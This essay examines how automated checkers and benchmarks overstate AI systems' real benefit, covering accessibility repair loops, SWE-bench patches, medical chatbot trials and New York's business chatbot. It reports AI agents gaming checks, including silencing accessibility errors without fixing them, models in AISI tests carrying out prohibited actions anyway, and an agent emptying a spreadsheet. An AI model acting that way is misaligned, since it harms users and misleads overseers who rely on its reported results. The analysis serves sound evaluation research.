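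The incentives in software audits are much the same, since the company being audited also chooses and pays the auditor. DeepDelver alleges that a contact at one audit firm offered SOC 2 and a second certification together for under $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work for both audits. The auditor would earn the same fee for signing quickly and would lose money by working longer.

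The Gujarat reform may not work as well for software. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two readings. Someone could also recheck whether a laptop is encrypted or a former employee's account still works, but it is harder to recheck whether a board discussed security seriously. The Gujarat auditors also measured pollution directly, while a SOC 2 auditor examines controls, and even an honest report on controls is only indirect evidence that customers' data is safe.

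The experiment also can't show which of the changes had the largest effect. Random assignment without repeat measurements might have achieved little, since an auditor could still save time by inventing the readings.

The effect of a report also depends on who receives it and what they do next. In Gujarat it went to a regulator that could close a plant. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a second experiment that the same four researchers ran there over the same period. They doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. For a public body with few inspectors, choosing where to send them may therefore matter more than adding visits.

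A SOC 2 report usually goes to a business customer. DeepDelver found that quite a few large customers never opened the report, while others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it. The company lost several deals because it couldn't answer those requests honestly.

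## When an AI model writes the repair, does it remove the problem or only the error?

A developer with a long accessibility report can now pass it to an AI model and ask the model to fix the code. Many systems for this work in a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

```text
repeat up to 20 times:
    errors = run_checker(page)
    if there are no errors:
        stop
    page = ask_model_to_fix(page, errors)
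```

The checker's output determines both what the model changes and when it stops. The checker never flags a fault that no rule covers, and it accepts any edit that clears an error, whether or not the edit fixes the problem.

### One missing label

Suppose a shop's checkout page has a box for the customer's postcode. The word "Postcode" appears beside the box on the screen, but nothing in the code connects the two, so a checker reports a form field without a label. Any of these edits would clear the error:

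```html
<!-- Before -->
<span>Postcode</span>
<input type="text" name="postcode">

<!-- A real fix -->
<label for="pc">Postcode</label>
<input type="text" id="pc" name="postcode">

<!-- A meaningless label -->
<span>Postcode</span>
<input type="text" name="postcode" aria-label="input">

<!-- The box removed -->
<span>Postcode</span>
```

After the real fix, a screen reader announces "Postcode" when the shopper reaches the box. With the meaningless label, it announces "input", and the shopper has to guess what to type. If the model removes the box, nobody can enter a postcode, so sighted customers would soon complain. The model could instead leave the box on the screen but hide it from screen readers and take it out of the Tab order. Customers who use a mouse would notice nothing, while a blind shopper might never learn that the box exists.

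A current model would very probably write the real label here, because the right word is next to the box. With harder faults, repeated attempts can do harm. Suppose each attempt at a difficult fault has a 5% chance of fixing it, a 10% chance of only silencing the error, and an 85% chance of changing nothing. After one attempt the error is usually still in the report, so the developer knows about it. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that it is still there is

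0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The other 96% consists of 32% real fixes and 64% false passes. The extra attempts produce many more real fixes than a single attempt, but they also hide most of the problems they don't solve.

### Repairs that a checker judged

In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026) gave 308 faulty HTML files to the language model Kimi K2.5 to repair. They checked the repairs with axe-core and an HTML validator, and compared each page's structure before and after. After one attempt, the average number of violations per file fell from 3.98 to 1.68. About 80% of the files had fewer violations, but only 25.7% had none.

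A loop with up to three attempts cost 52% more and did no better, with 23.7% of files free of violations. Oyelayo and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts add cost without improving the repairs. However, their loop accepted any repair that reduced the number of violations and kept the page valid and similar in structure. It accepted 67% of the files after the first attempt, so at least 43% of all files left the loop while axe still reported violations. The study therefore provides little evidence about a loop that continues until axe reports no violations.

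Some repairs created new faults, including empty labels and attributes that hid working controls from screen readers. About 30% of the repaired files also had a noticeably different structure, which isn't always harmful. The most common violation was content outside the page's landmarks (marked regions such as the navigation and the main content), and moving content into a landmark changes the structure. The landmark rule is a recommendation from Deque, not a WCAG requirement, so some files with remaining violations may have met the standard.

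Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A11YRepair*, worked on the source code of 60 real web projects with 8,886 violations. Their system groups related violations, finds the files responsible, and asks OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, to fix each group together. It resolved 76.8% of the violations at an average cost of $0.018 each, according to IBM's accessibility checker. The formula was

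solve rate = (violations before − violations after) ÷ violations before.

By this formula, deleting the postcode box would count as much as labelling it. The system rejects an edit if the page no longer displays correctly or the browser reports new errors, but a page can still display correctly with one box missing.

Grouping the violations also reduced side effects. On ten of the projects, the system introduced 172 new violations, compared with 310 for an older system that fixed violations one at a time. In one case, a model gave some icons a title and later added a conflicting label where the page used them. People who control a computer by voice say the words they see on the screen, and the command can fail if the name in the code is different.

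Oyelayo and colleagues report that an earlier repair method, Fathallah, Hernández and Staab's *AccessGuru* (2025), cut violation scores by up to 84%, a figure that also came from a checker.

### Repairs that people judged

In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends a page's style rules to a small AI model on the user's own computer and applies the rules the model writes in reply. They tried six models on ten commercial sites with obvious faults and ten sites known for good accessibility. One human evaluator counted violations of 18 criteria, such as contrast and text size, before and after each change.

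One of the six models never produced usable style rules. In 100 trials of the other five, 24 made a page better and 20 made it worse. On the sites that were already accessible, 14 trials helped and 14 did harm. The models could often improve text size and line spacing with one broad rule, but contrast depends on which colours are next to each other on the screen, and the models saw only the style rules. No disabled people took part, and only one evaluator scored the pages, so some scores may have been wrong.

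Blind users tested the pages in Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues' *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025). The researchers first interviewed six screen reader users, who complained about shops that mark every category as a heading or put reviews before the product's name. They built a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to reorganise shop pages. One version rewrites the whole page, and the other changes only the tags and labels. On an Amazon product page, Lighthouse found 16 violations in the original, one in the rewritten version and three in the version with new tags and labels.

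Fifteen screen reader users then tried all three versions of Mercari, an online marketplace chosen because they were unlikely to know it. The clearest difference was in how long they took to find a product's description. The researchers compared these times with a Friedman test, which ranks the versions for each person. With 15 people and three versions, the test statistic reaches its maximum of 30 only if everyone has the same ranking. The reported value is 30.00, so every participant was fastest on the rewritten page and slowest on the original.

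The ratings are less reliable. On average, participants rated the rewritten version 5 out of 5, the version with new tags 4.57 and the original 3.14. Those averages are possible with seven people but not with 15, and the paper's introduction does mention seven participants. The tasks also ended at the product page, so nobody tried to pay.

The model sometimes left out content, such as product links on Amazon's long search results pages. A checker can't flag a link that no longer exists, and a shopper who hears only the new page can't tell that a product is missing. Yu and colleagues wrote a program to put missing links back, and showed a rewritten page only if its text was at least 90% similar to the original. But even a page that is 98% similar could have the wrong price.

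| Study | What the model changed | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AccessGuru* | HTML | Checker | Violation scores up to 84% lower |
| Huang and colleagues | Source code | Checker | 76.8% of violations resolved |
| Oyelayo and colleagues | HTML | Checker, plus tests of validity and structure | 80.2% of files improved, 25.7% had no violations left |
| Wanscher and colleagues | Styles in the browser | One evaluator | 24 trials better, 20 worse, out of 100 |
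| Yu and colleagues | HTML in the browser | Checkers and blind users | Fewer violations, and every user found the description faster |

The studies that relied on a checker all report large gains, while the one with a human evaluator found almost as much harm as improvement. But that study also used the smallest models and let them change only styles, so the difference may have little to do with whether a checker or a person judged the repairs. Yu and colleagues' study is a better comparison because checkers and users assessed the same kind of repair, and both ranked the rewritten pages best. One reason may be that the researchers designed the repairs around users' complaints instead of a list of errors.

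### Code that passes its tests

Programmers use automated tests much as website owners use accessibility checkers, and AI-written code can pass those tests without fixing the problem. Meta's AutoPatchBench (2025) tests whether AI models can fix security flaws that make a program crash. Many of the patches that stopped the crash failed stricter tests. Suppose a photo program crashes when it opens a damaged image. A patch that makes it refuse every image of that file type would stop the crash, but users could no longer open their undamaged photos of that type.

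METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) has the most direct comparison between an automated test and human experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects that uses automated tests to decide whether a change resolves the issue. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 of the changes and said whether they would accept each one. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

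The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so expert judgement is evidently noisy too. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, which means a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

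Not all of these rejected changes would fail the person served. The maintainers rejected some because the code was untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which a user may never notice. Others left the original issue unsolved or broke something else. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so the share of rejected changes may well be lower now. It is unclear from METR's data whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates was closing. Test scores rose faster across all five models, but the difference was small and uncertain among the leading models alone.

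Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that is equally good. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed test-failing changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

### When agents cheat

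An AI agent can also get a clean report by cheating. If it can access all of a project's files, it could switch off the rule about labels in the checker's settings.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its evaluations of AI models. It defines cheating as any action that is outside a task's scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules. It didn't prompt any models to cheat. Another AI model checks the record of each run for cheating, but AISI warns that this monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher than measured.

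Every frontier model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least once, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. AISI adds that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same. The US standards agency, NIST, also found agents that solved a task with information they weren't meant to have. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that NIST's tool detected, but the tool may have missed others.

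Such tests measure deliberate shortcuts, which are only one source of false passes. A model that never cheats could still write many useless labels. If it labels the postcode box "input" because it has misunderstood the page, it hasn't broken any rule. Removing the box might not count as cheating either, unless the instructions prohibited it.

### Helping the user without changing the page

AskEase, the step-by-step assistant in *From Struggle to Success*, avoids this problem by leaving the page or program as it is. Its developers, most of them at Microsoft, tested it with 12 blind people on unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. Each person had 20 minutes for two tasks with AskEase and 20 minutes for two similar tasks with their usual tools. They completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 without it.

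This measures outcomes, because a task counted only if the participant completed it correctly. The study was small, and one participant did better without AskEase. That person, a programmer, had an AI coding agent complete both Excel tasks in under eight minutes, although the agent emptied the spreadsheet along the way.

AskEase also made mistakes. It suggested a shortcut that clashed with another program and described Chrome menus that don't exist. But a user who follows a wrong instruction often finds out at once and can ask again, whereas a wrong label can stay on a website for years. In a separate test of 45 tasks, two of the researchers turned off their screens and followed AskEase's instructions with a screen reader. The first answer was enough for 18 tasks, and further help got them through another 25. One of the two failures was drawing a red circle in Paint, which required dragging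 the mouse.

That failure shows the limit of guidance. If a shop's order button doesn't respond to the keyboard and the screen reader can't work around it, no instructions will help the shopper place an order. The barrier also remains for everyone without the assistant.

### Editing the source and checking more

Removing the barrier for everyone requires changing the shop's own code, which an AI model can do and an overlay can't. An overlay has to infer what the postcode box is for from the finished page, while a model with access to the source code can read the code that saves the box's contents as the customer's postcode. Huang and colleagues report that projects from Google, Microsoft, IBM and others have merged some of the patches their system wrote, so at least some AI repairs satisfy the people responsible for the code.

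A model's repairs can also be put through more tests than a single checker provides. After a disappointing first experiment, Wanscher and colleagues built a loop that keeps an edit only if it reduces the number of violations and adds no new type of violation. They tested the loop with prepared edits instead of a model's. It rejected all 126 harmful edits and accepted correct repairs for all 30 faulty pages. However, the loop protects only against harms that its checks measure. A style rule that hid faint text would also reduce the number of violations, so the loop would probably keep it.

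Additional checks work best when they look for different things. For the postcode box, a developer might use these:

| Check after the repair | Real label | Label "input" | Box removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field has a label | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The page has the same fields as before | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The label matches the words on the screen | Pass | Fail | Nothing to test |
| A script places a test order by keyboard | Pass | Pass | Fail |

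The script in the last row passes the label "input" because its author specified which box takes the postcode, information a blind shopper doesn't have. Ge and colleagues suggest that their rules for keyboard behaviour, which test what happens after each key press, could also help validate repairs.

AI repairs are cheap enough to leave money for this extra checking. At Huang and colleagues' average of $0.018 per violation, 50 attempted repairs would cost about 90 cents, so a shop could spend nearly all of its repair budget on paying people to test the results.

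## Do assistants that score well on tests help the people who use them?

Businesses and public bodies also offer the public AI assistants that answer questions about symptoms, orders or city rules. The usual checker for an assistant is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A high score is good evidence that the model can answer those questions. But the person served has to describe a problem in their own words, make sense of the reply and decide what to do, and most benchmarks don't test any of that.

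### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost in those steps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of illness at home, including one about a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best of five courses of action for each scenario, from self-care to an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The participants, all adults living in the UK, had to choose a course of action and list the conditions behind their choice.

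The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Chose the best action, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with participants |
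|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In all three chatbot groups, fewer than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the best action. The control group chose the best action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which puts its rate at up to about 48%.

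For a patient, going to the right place for care matters more than knowing the name of the illness. The models on their own identified the right place only 56.3% of the time on average, so many people would have received the wrong advice even if they and the models had communicated perfectly.

### Where the exchange broke down

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Less than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So in roughly half or more of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't list one.

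To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how the model could reply.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

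The second loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions on average (the difference from Llama 3 could be chance).

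The participants weren't ill; they were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario. Someone with a real headache can answer questions the scenario didn't cover and has more reason to read the reply carefully. But they are also under more stress and have no written summary of their symptoms. It's hard to say which way these differences affect the results.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials like this are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the result. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the participants' success rate at naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their success rate at choosing an action. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam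 questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, so people couldn't use them to predict which scenarios or models would cause trouble. Scores that were always too high could still have been useful if they had allowed that prediction.

The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that acted as patients. In 300 simulated conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

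To test whether simulated patients at least had trouble with the same scenarios, the researchers fitted a line for each model:

human success = a + b × simulated success

If b were 1, a scenario that was 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients would also be 10 points easier for people. For choosing an action, b was between 0.20 and 0.33, so a 10-point difference in the simulation corresponded to about two or three points among people. For naming conditions, b was between −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates little or no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give little support for using simulated patients in place of people.

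Tests with simulated patients can still expose some weaknesses. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns. Models may therefore be worse at asking questions than their knowledge would suggest.

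### Has the gap narrowed?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. No published trial seems to have repeated the comparison with a current leading model and a control group without a chatbot. Two large trials from Google cover parts of the problem.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app to describe their own symptoms to a chatbot, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. In the basic version, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation. The other four were designed to draw out more information before the final diagnosis, and their accuracy was 27.6% higher on average. A case counted as accurate if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported getting from a health professional. Independent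 clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot.

That gain makes sense, because doctors also rely heavily on questioning patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one. The paper argues that most tests of medical models start too late, after someone has turned the patient's experience into a clinical description.

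Breda and colleagues attribute Bean and colleagues' result largely to laypeople giving incomplete or misleading information, but that explains only part of it. Bean and colleagues found a drop of about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and another of at least 34 afterwards. A better interview addresses the first drop. The Fitbit trial measured the accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions, so it can't show whether participants understood them or chose the right care.

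The second trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. Some used a basic chatbot with minimal instructions, while others used a structured one that gathered background, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor. All versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any benchmark of the underlying model would have given them the same score. Yet among people who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the basic one.

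Feeling prepared does not guarantee a better appointment. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, 59 respondents had seen a clinician. About 72% of the structured group and 69% of the basic group had raised the topics they prepared, a difference that means little with so few people. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Chatbots can probably now get better information out of patients, at least when they're designed to ask for it. There is much less evidence on whether patients act more wisely afterwards.

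Tests of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, are another reason for caution. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, as people's own descriptions often do.

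However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format affects how many failures it records. If so, a bad score is also an uncertain guide to what happens to users.

### When the user is a professional

Some trials find that a model with strong medical knowledge helps the person using it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of those without.

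The results for qualified doctors are mixed but may be improving. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

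Medical students and doctors can describe a case in clinical terms and recognise a poor suggestion, the two steps the public had trouble with. A test of medical knowledge may therefore be a better guide for a tool sold to hospitals than for one offered to patients. These trials show that capable models can help medical students and doctors, but not that higher-scoring models help them more, which would require comparing several models.

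### Equal scores, different work

Two models with the same test score may perform differently in practice, even for expert users. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. An employer with different tasks might find a smaller gap or the opposite order, so the result is mainly a reason for buyers to try out models on their own work.

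Benchmarks can also hide how often a model fails on a task it usually gets right. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Quite rare errors can produce a drop of that size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right five times in a row is

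0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

An assistant that answers thousands of people will get the same question many times in slightly different words, and its answers may differ. The two participants who described the same bleed got opposite advice. Neither of them could tell from an average score whether their own answer was wrong.

### New York's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services, and used Microsoft's AI service. According to THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation, the announcement promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

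That promise was about where the information came from. A chatbot that draws on accurate official pages can still give a wrong answer if it picks an irrelevant page or misstates what a page says. The city doesn't appear to have published any pre-launch test of the chatbot's answers. *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, from NYU, quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a professor there, who criticised the city for releasing software that was "unproven" and lacked oversight.

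Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recalls what they found:

- It gave answers that would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.
- It suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a form of federal housing assistance.
- It told users that a business could refuse cash, although a city law from 2020 forbids this.
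- It didn't know the minimum wage.

A landlord who got the answer about vouchers might have been pleased with it. But the housing rules protect tenants, who had no part in the conversation and couldn't have corrected it. A survey of the chatbot's users would have missed them. It isn't known how many businesses followed the unlawful advice.

The city kept the chatbot online after the first report (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Real users do ask questions that testers don't think of, but reporters had found serious errors on basic questions about tips, rent and wages that the city could have asked before the launch.

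The city then added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. That was sensible, but it took away much of the reason to ask a chatbot about city rules. The city also corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. A narrower chatbot makes fewer mistakes but helps fewer people, so counting errors alone wouldn't show whether the service got better.

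Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans in January 2026 to shut the chatbot down. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the news reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February it was gone, and a notice on its web page said that the "beta test has ended". The test had lasted more than two years, and it had continued for nearly two years after reporters published the chatbot's errors.

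Other governments still offer such services. Gounder, a doctor, put 37 questions to the US government's chatbot in 2026 and found that it got some right and some wrong (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

### How an abandoned conversation counts as a success

A business with a customer service bot often tracks its containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human employee. This is easy to record and shows roughly how much staff time the bot saves, but it doesn't show why the conversations ended.

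Suppose a shop's bot has 1,000 conversations a month. At first, customers can reach an employee by pressing a button. The shop then hides the button behind several menus, and 200 of the customers who would have used it give up instead. All these figures are invented:

| How the conversation ends | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 400 | 400 |
| The customer gives up | 150 | 350 |
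| The customer leaves with a wrong answer | 100 | 100 |
| An employee solves the problem | 350 | 150 |
| Containment rate | 65% | 85% |
| Problems solved | 75% | 55% |

The containment rate rises by 20 points although the bot is no better, and 200 more customers leave without help. If the business counts containment as success, each of those 200 customers is a false pass. A manager who saw only the containment rate would probably want to keep the new design.

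Businesses may also count cases as resolved once they close them. UserWay allegedly closed a support case while BloomsyBox still faced a lawsuit, and by that measure the case would count as a success.

Customer surveys are poor evidence of whether advice was right, because people can't always judge the answers they get. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better chatbots from the worse, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. That study was very small, but Tan and colleagues found much the same in their larger trial, where patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. Surveys do record whether people felt helped, which clinicians can't judge from a transcript.

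Surveys and reviews also tend to miss the people who left. In Tan and colleagues' trial, 42.3% of the conversations ended before the participant had finished preparing, and the clinicians rated only finished ones. The researchers warn that these ratings may be too favourable if people left because of the chatbot's faults. Of the 725 conversations with the structured version, only 381 led to a survey response, and in about 281 of those the participant felt prepared. That is 73.8% of the responses but only 39% of all the conversations with that version. The true share is probably in between, since some people who didn't respond will also have felt prepared.

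Almost the same share of people left early with the basic chatbot (41.1%) as with the structured one (42.5%). A company that tracked only completed conversations would have seen little difference between them, even though users rated them very differently. Both would also have had a containment rate of 100%, since neither could transfer anyone to an employee.

Some people who leave early have got what they came for. A patient may close the app because it has suggested the right question for the doctor, or because it has asked about the same symptom three times, and both are logged as unfinished conversations. Research on health chatbots often can't distinguish these cases either. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found ten studies on symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mostly on what people said about the chatbots and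 how they used them. The experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice mostly measured what they intended to do.

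## How can an evaluation measure the outcome for the person served?

A city benefits office might have an AI assistant on its website for tenants who need help with their rent. After each conversation, a second model, the checker, reads the transcript and passes it if the assistant's answers match the office's published rules and cover every item on a list. A tenant whose conversation passes can still get no money, perhaps because they uploaded the wrong proof of rent or gave up on the upload page. The transcript records neither event, so the office has to track what happens to tenants after the conversation ends.

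### Whose success, and what counts as success

The person served is the tenant, whose task is to get a correct decision in time to pay the rent. The office should base its list of tasks on the needs of everyone who contacts it, including by phone and at the counter, because people who couldn't use the assistant may not appear in the assistant's logs.

The definition of success must also be acceptable to tenants. For someone who isn't entitled to the payment, a correct refusal with a clear reason could count as success. Tenants and welfare advisers should help write the definition, and the office should settle it before anyone sees results, so that no one can pick the version that makes the results look best.

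People will still disagree about whether the assistant succeeded if the tenant got the money but had to phone twice. The office doesn't have to settle that, because it can publish two rates, say 56% who got a correct decision and 41% who got one without phoning. If a new version of the assistant raises both, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If it raises one and lowers the other, the office has to decide which matters more, a tradeoff that a single score would not show.

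### Watching people try

The office then invites a random sample of people with real claims to make, and pays them for their time. They use their own phones, computers and settings, so a blind tenant uses their everyday screen reader. An observer watches without helping and records whether a complete claim arrives in the office's system.

This costs far more than running a checker. At an invented price of $150 a session, 200 sessions would cost $30,000. But it takes fewer people to find a common barrier than to measure a success rate. If a barrier stops one person in five, the chance that at least one of ten participants runs into it is

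1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Ten sessions, costing $1,500, would therefore reveal most barriers that common. They would probably miss a barrier that affects only one person in a hundred, so the office should also recruit people who are likely to meet the rarer barriers, including users of screen readers, magnifiers and voice control.

Privacy is a harder problem than cost, because a claim for rent support contains details of income, family and sometimes health. Participants have to consent, and they need to know that refusing won't affect their claim. The office can delete any recording once it has noted a few facts, such as whether the claim was complete. Someone who doesn't want to show their own claim can work through an invented case, as the participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial did, though this is less realistic.

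Six weeks after a tenant's conversation with the product, a caseworker who hasn't seen the checker's result looks up whether the decision was correct, and an interviewer asks the tenant what else they had to do. This follow-up will show that some apparent successes were failures, such as a complete claim with the wrong start date, and that some tenants who left the conversation early had what they needed.

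Developers who release a new version every week can't wait six weeks for each result, but they can use the checker to catch sudden breakages the same day, and the share of complete claims as an early sign. The office should still wait for the follow-up before it announces that the assistant has improved. Until then, the office can limit the harm from a bad release by giving the new version to a random tenth of visitors first.

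Random assignment can also test whether the assistant helps at all. The office can show the assistant to a random half of visitors, give the rest only the ordinary form and a phone number, and compare the two groups' success rates. A 56% success rate with the assistant doesn't show that it helps, since 60% might have succeeded without it.

### Why the average isn't enough

Suppose 560 of 1,000 users succeed, but only 10 of the 50 who use a screen reader do. The success rate for screen reader users is 20%, compared with about 58% for everyone else. If an update then shut out every screen reader user, the overall rate would fall only from 56% to 55%, and a manager watching the average would hardly notice.

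A random sample of 200 would contain about ten screen reader users, too few to measure their success rate. The office could deliberately recruit 100 of them and 200 other people, and report the two groups separately. To get the overall rate, it would count each group according to its real share of users:

overall success = 0.05 × (rate for screen reader users) + 0.95 × (rate for everyone else)

An evaluation can measure outcomes for groups that have a specific reason to be at risk, since it can't cover every combination of language, age and disability. It can also publish the number of people each figure is based on. For very small groups, it should describe what went wrong instead of giving a percentage, which also protects participants from being recognised.

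### When the pass rate rises and success doesn't

The checker failed conversations that didn't mention every document a tenant might need, so the developers tuned the assistant to paste the full list into each one. The tenant still doesn't know which two documents apply to them.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the checker passes | 900 | 980 |
| Users who succeed, among those passes | 540 | 550 |
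| Conversations the checker fails | 100 | 20 |
| Users who succeed, among those failures | 20 | 4 |
| All users who succeed | 560 | 554 |
| False passes | 360 | 430 |

The pass rate rises from 90% to 98%, while overall success falls from 56% to 55.4%. Success among the passes falls from 60% to about 56%.

The pass rate rose by eight points with no sign of any benefit to the people using the assistant. The results don't show that the tuning hurt tenants, though. The 0.6-point drop in tenants' outcomes could easily be chance, because with 1,000 users in each period, the margin of error on the change is about 4.4 percentage points either way.

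The tuning made the checker worse at catching users who failed. Before tuning, 440 users failed and the checker flagged 80 of them (18%). Afterwards, 446 failed and it flagged 16 (under 4%). An employee who phoned every flagged user would now reach far fewer of the people who needed a call.

### Correcting the checker with a small human sample

The office can't follow up every conversation, but it can follow up a few and use them to correct the checker's verdicts on the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. It combines a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions, and it makes no assumptions about the program that supplied the predictions. For an average, the estimate is

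checker's average on all cases + average of (human verdict − checker verdict) on the sample.

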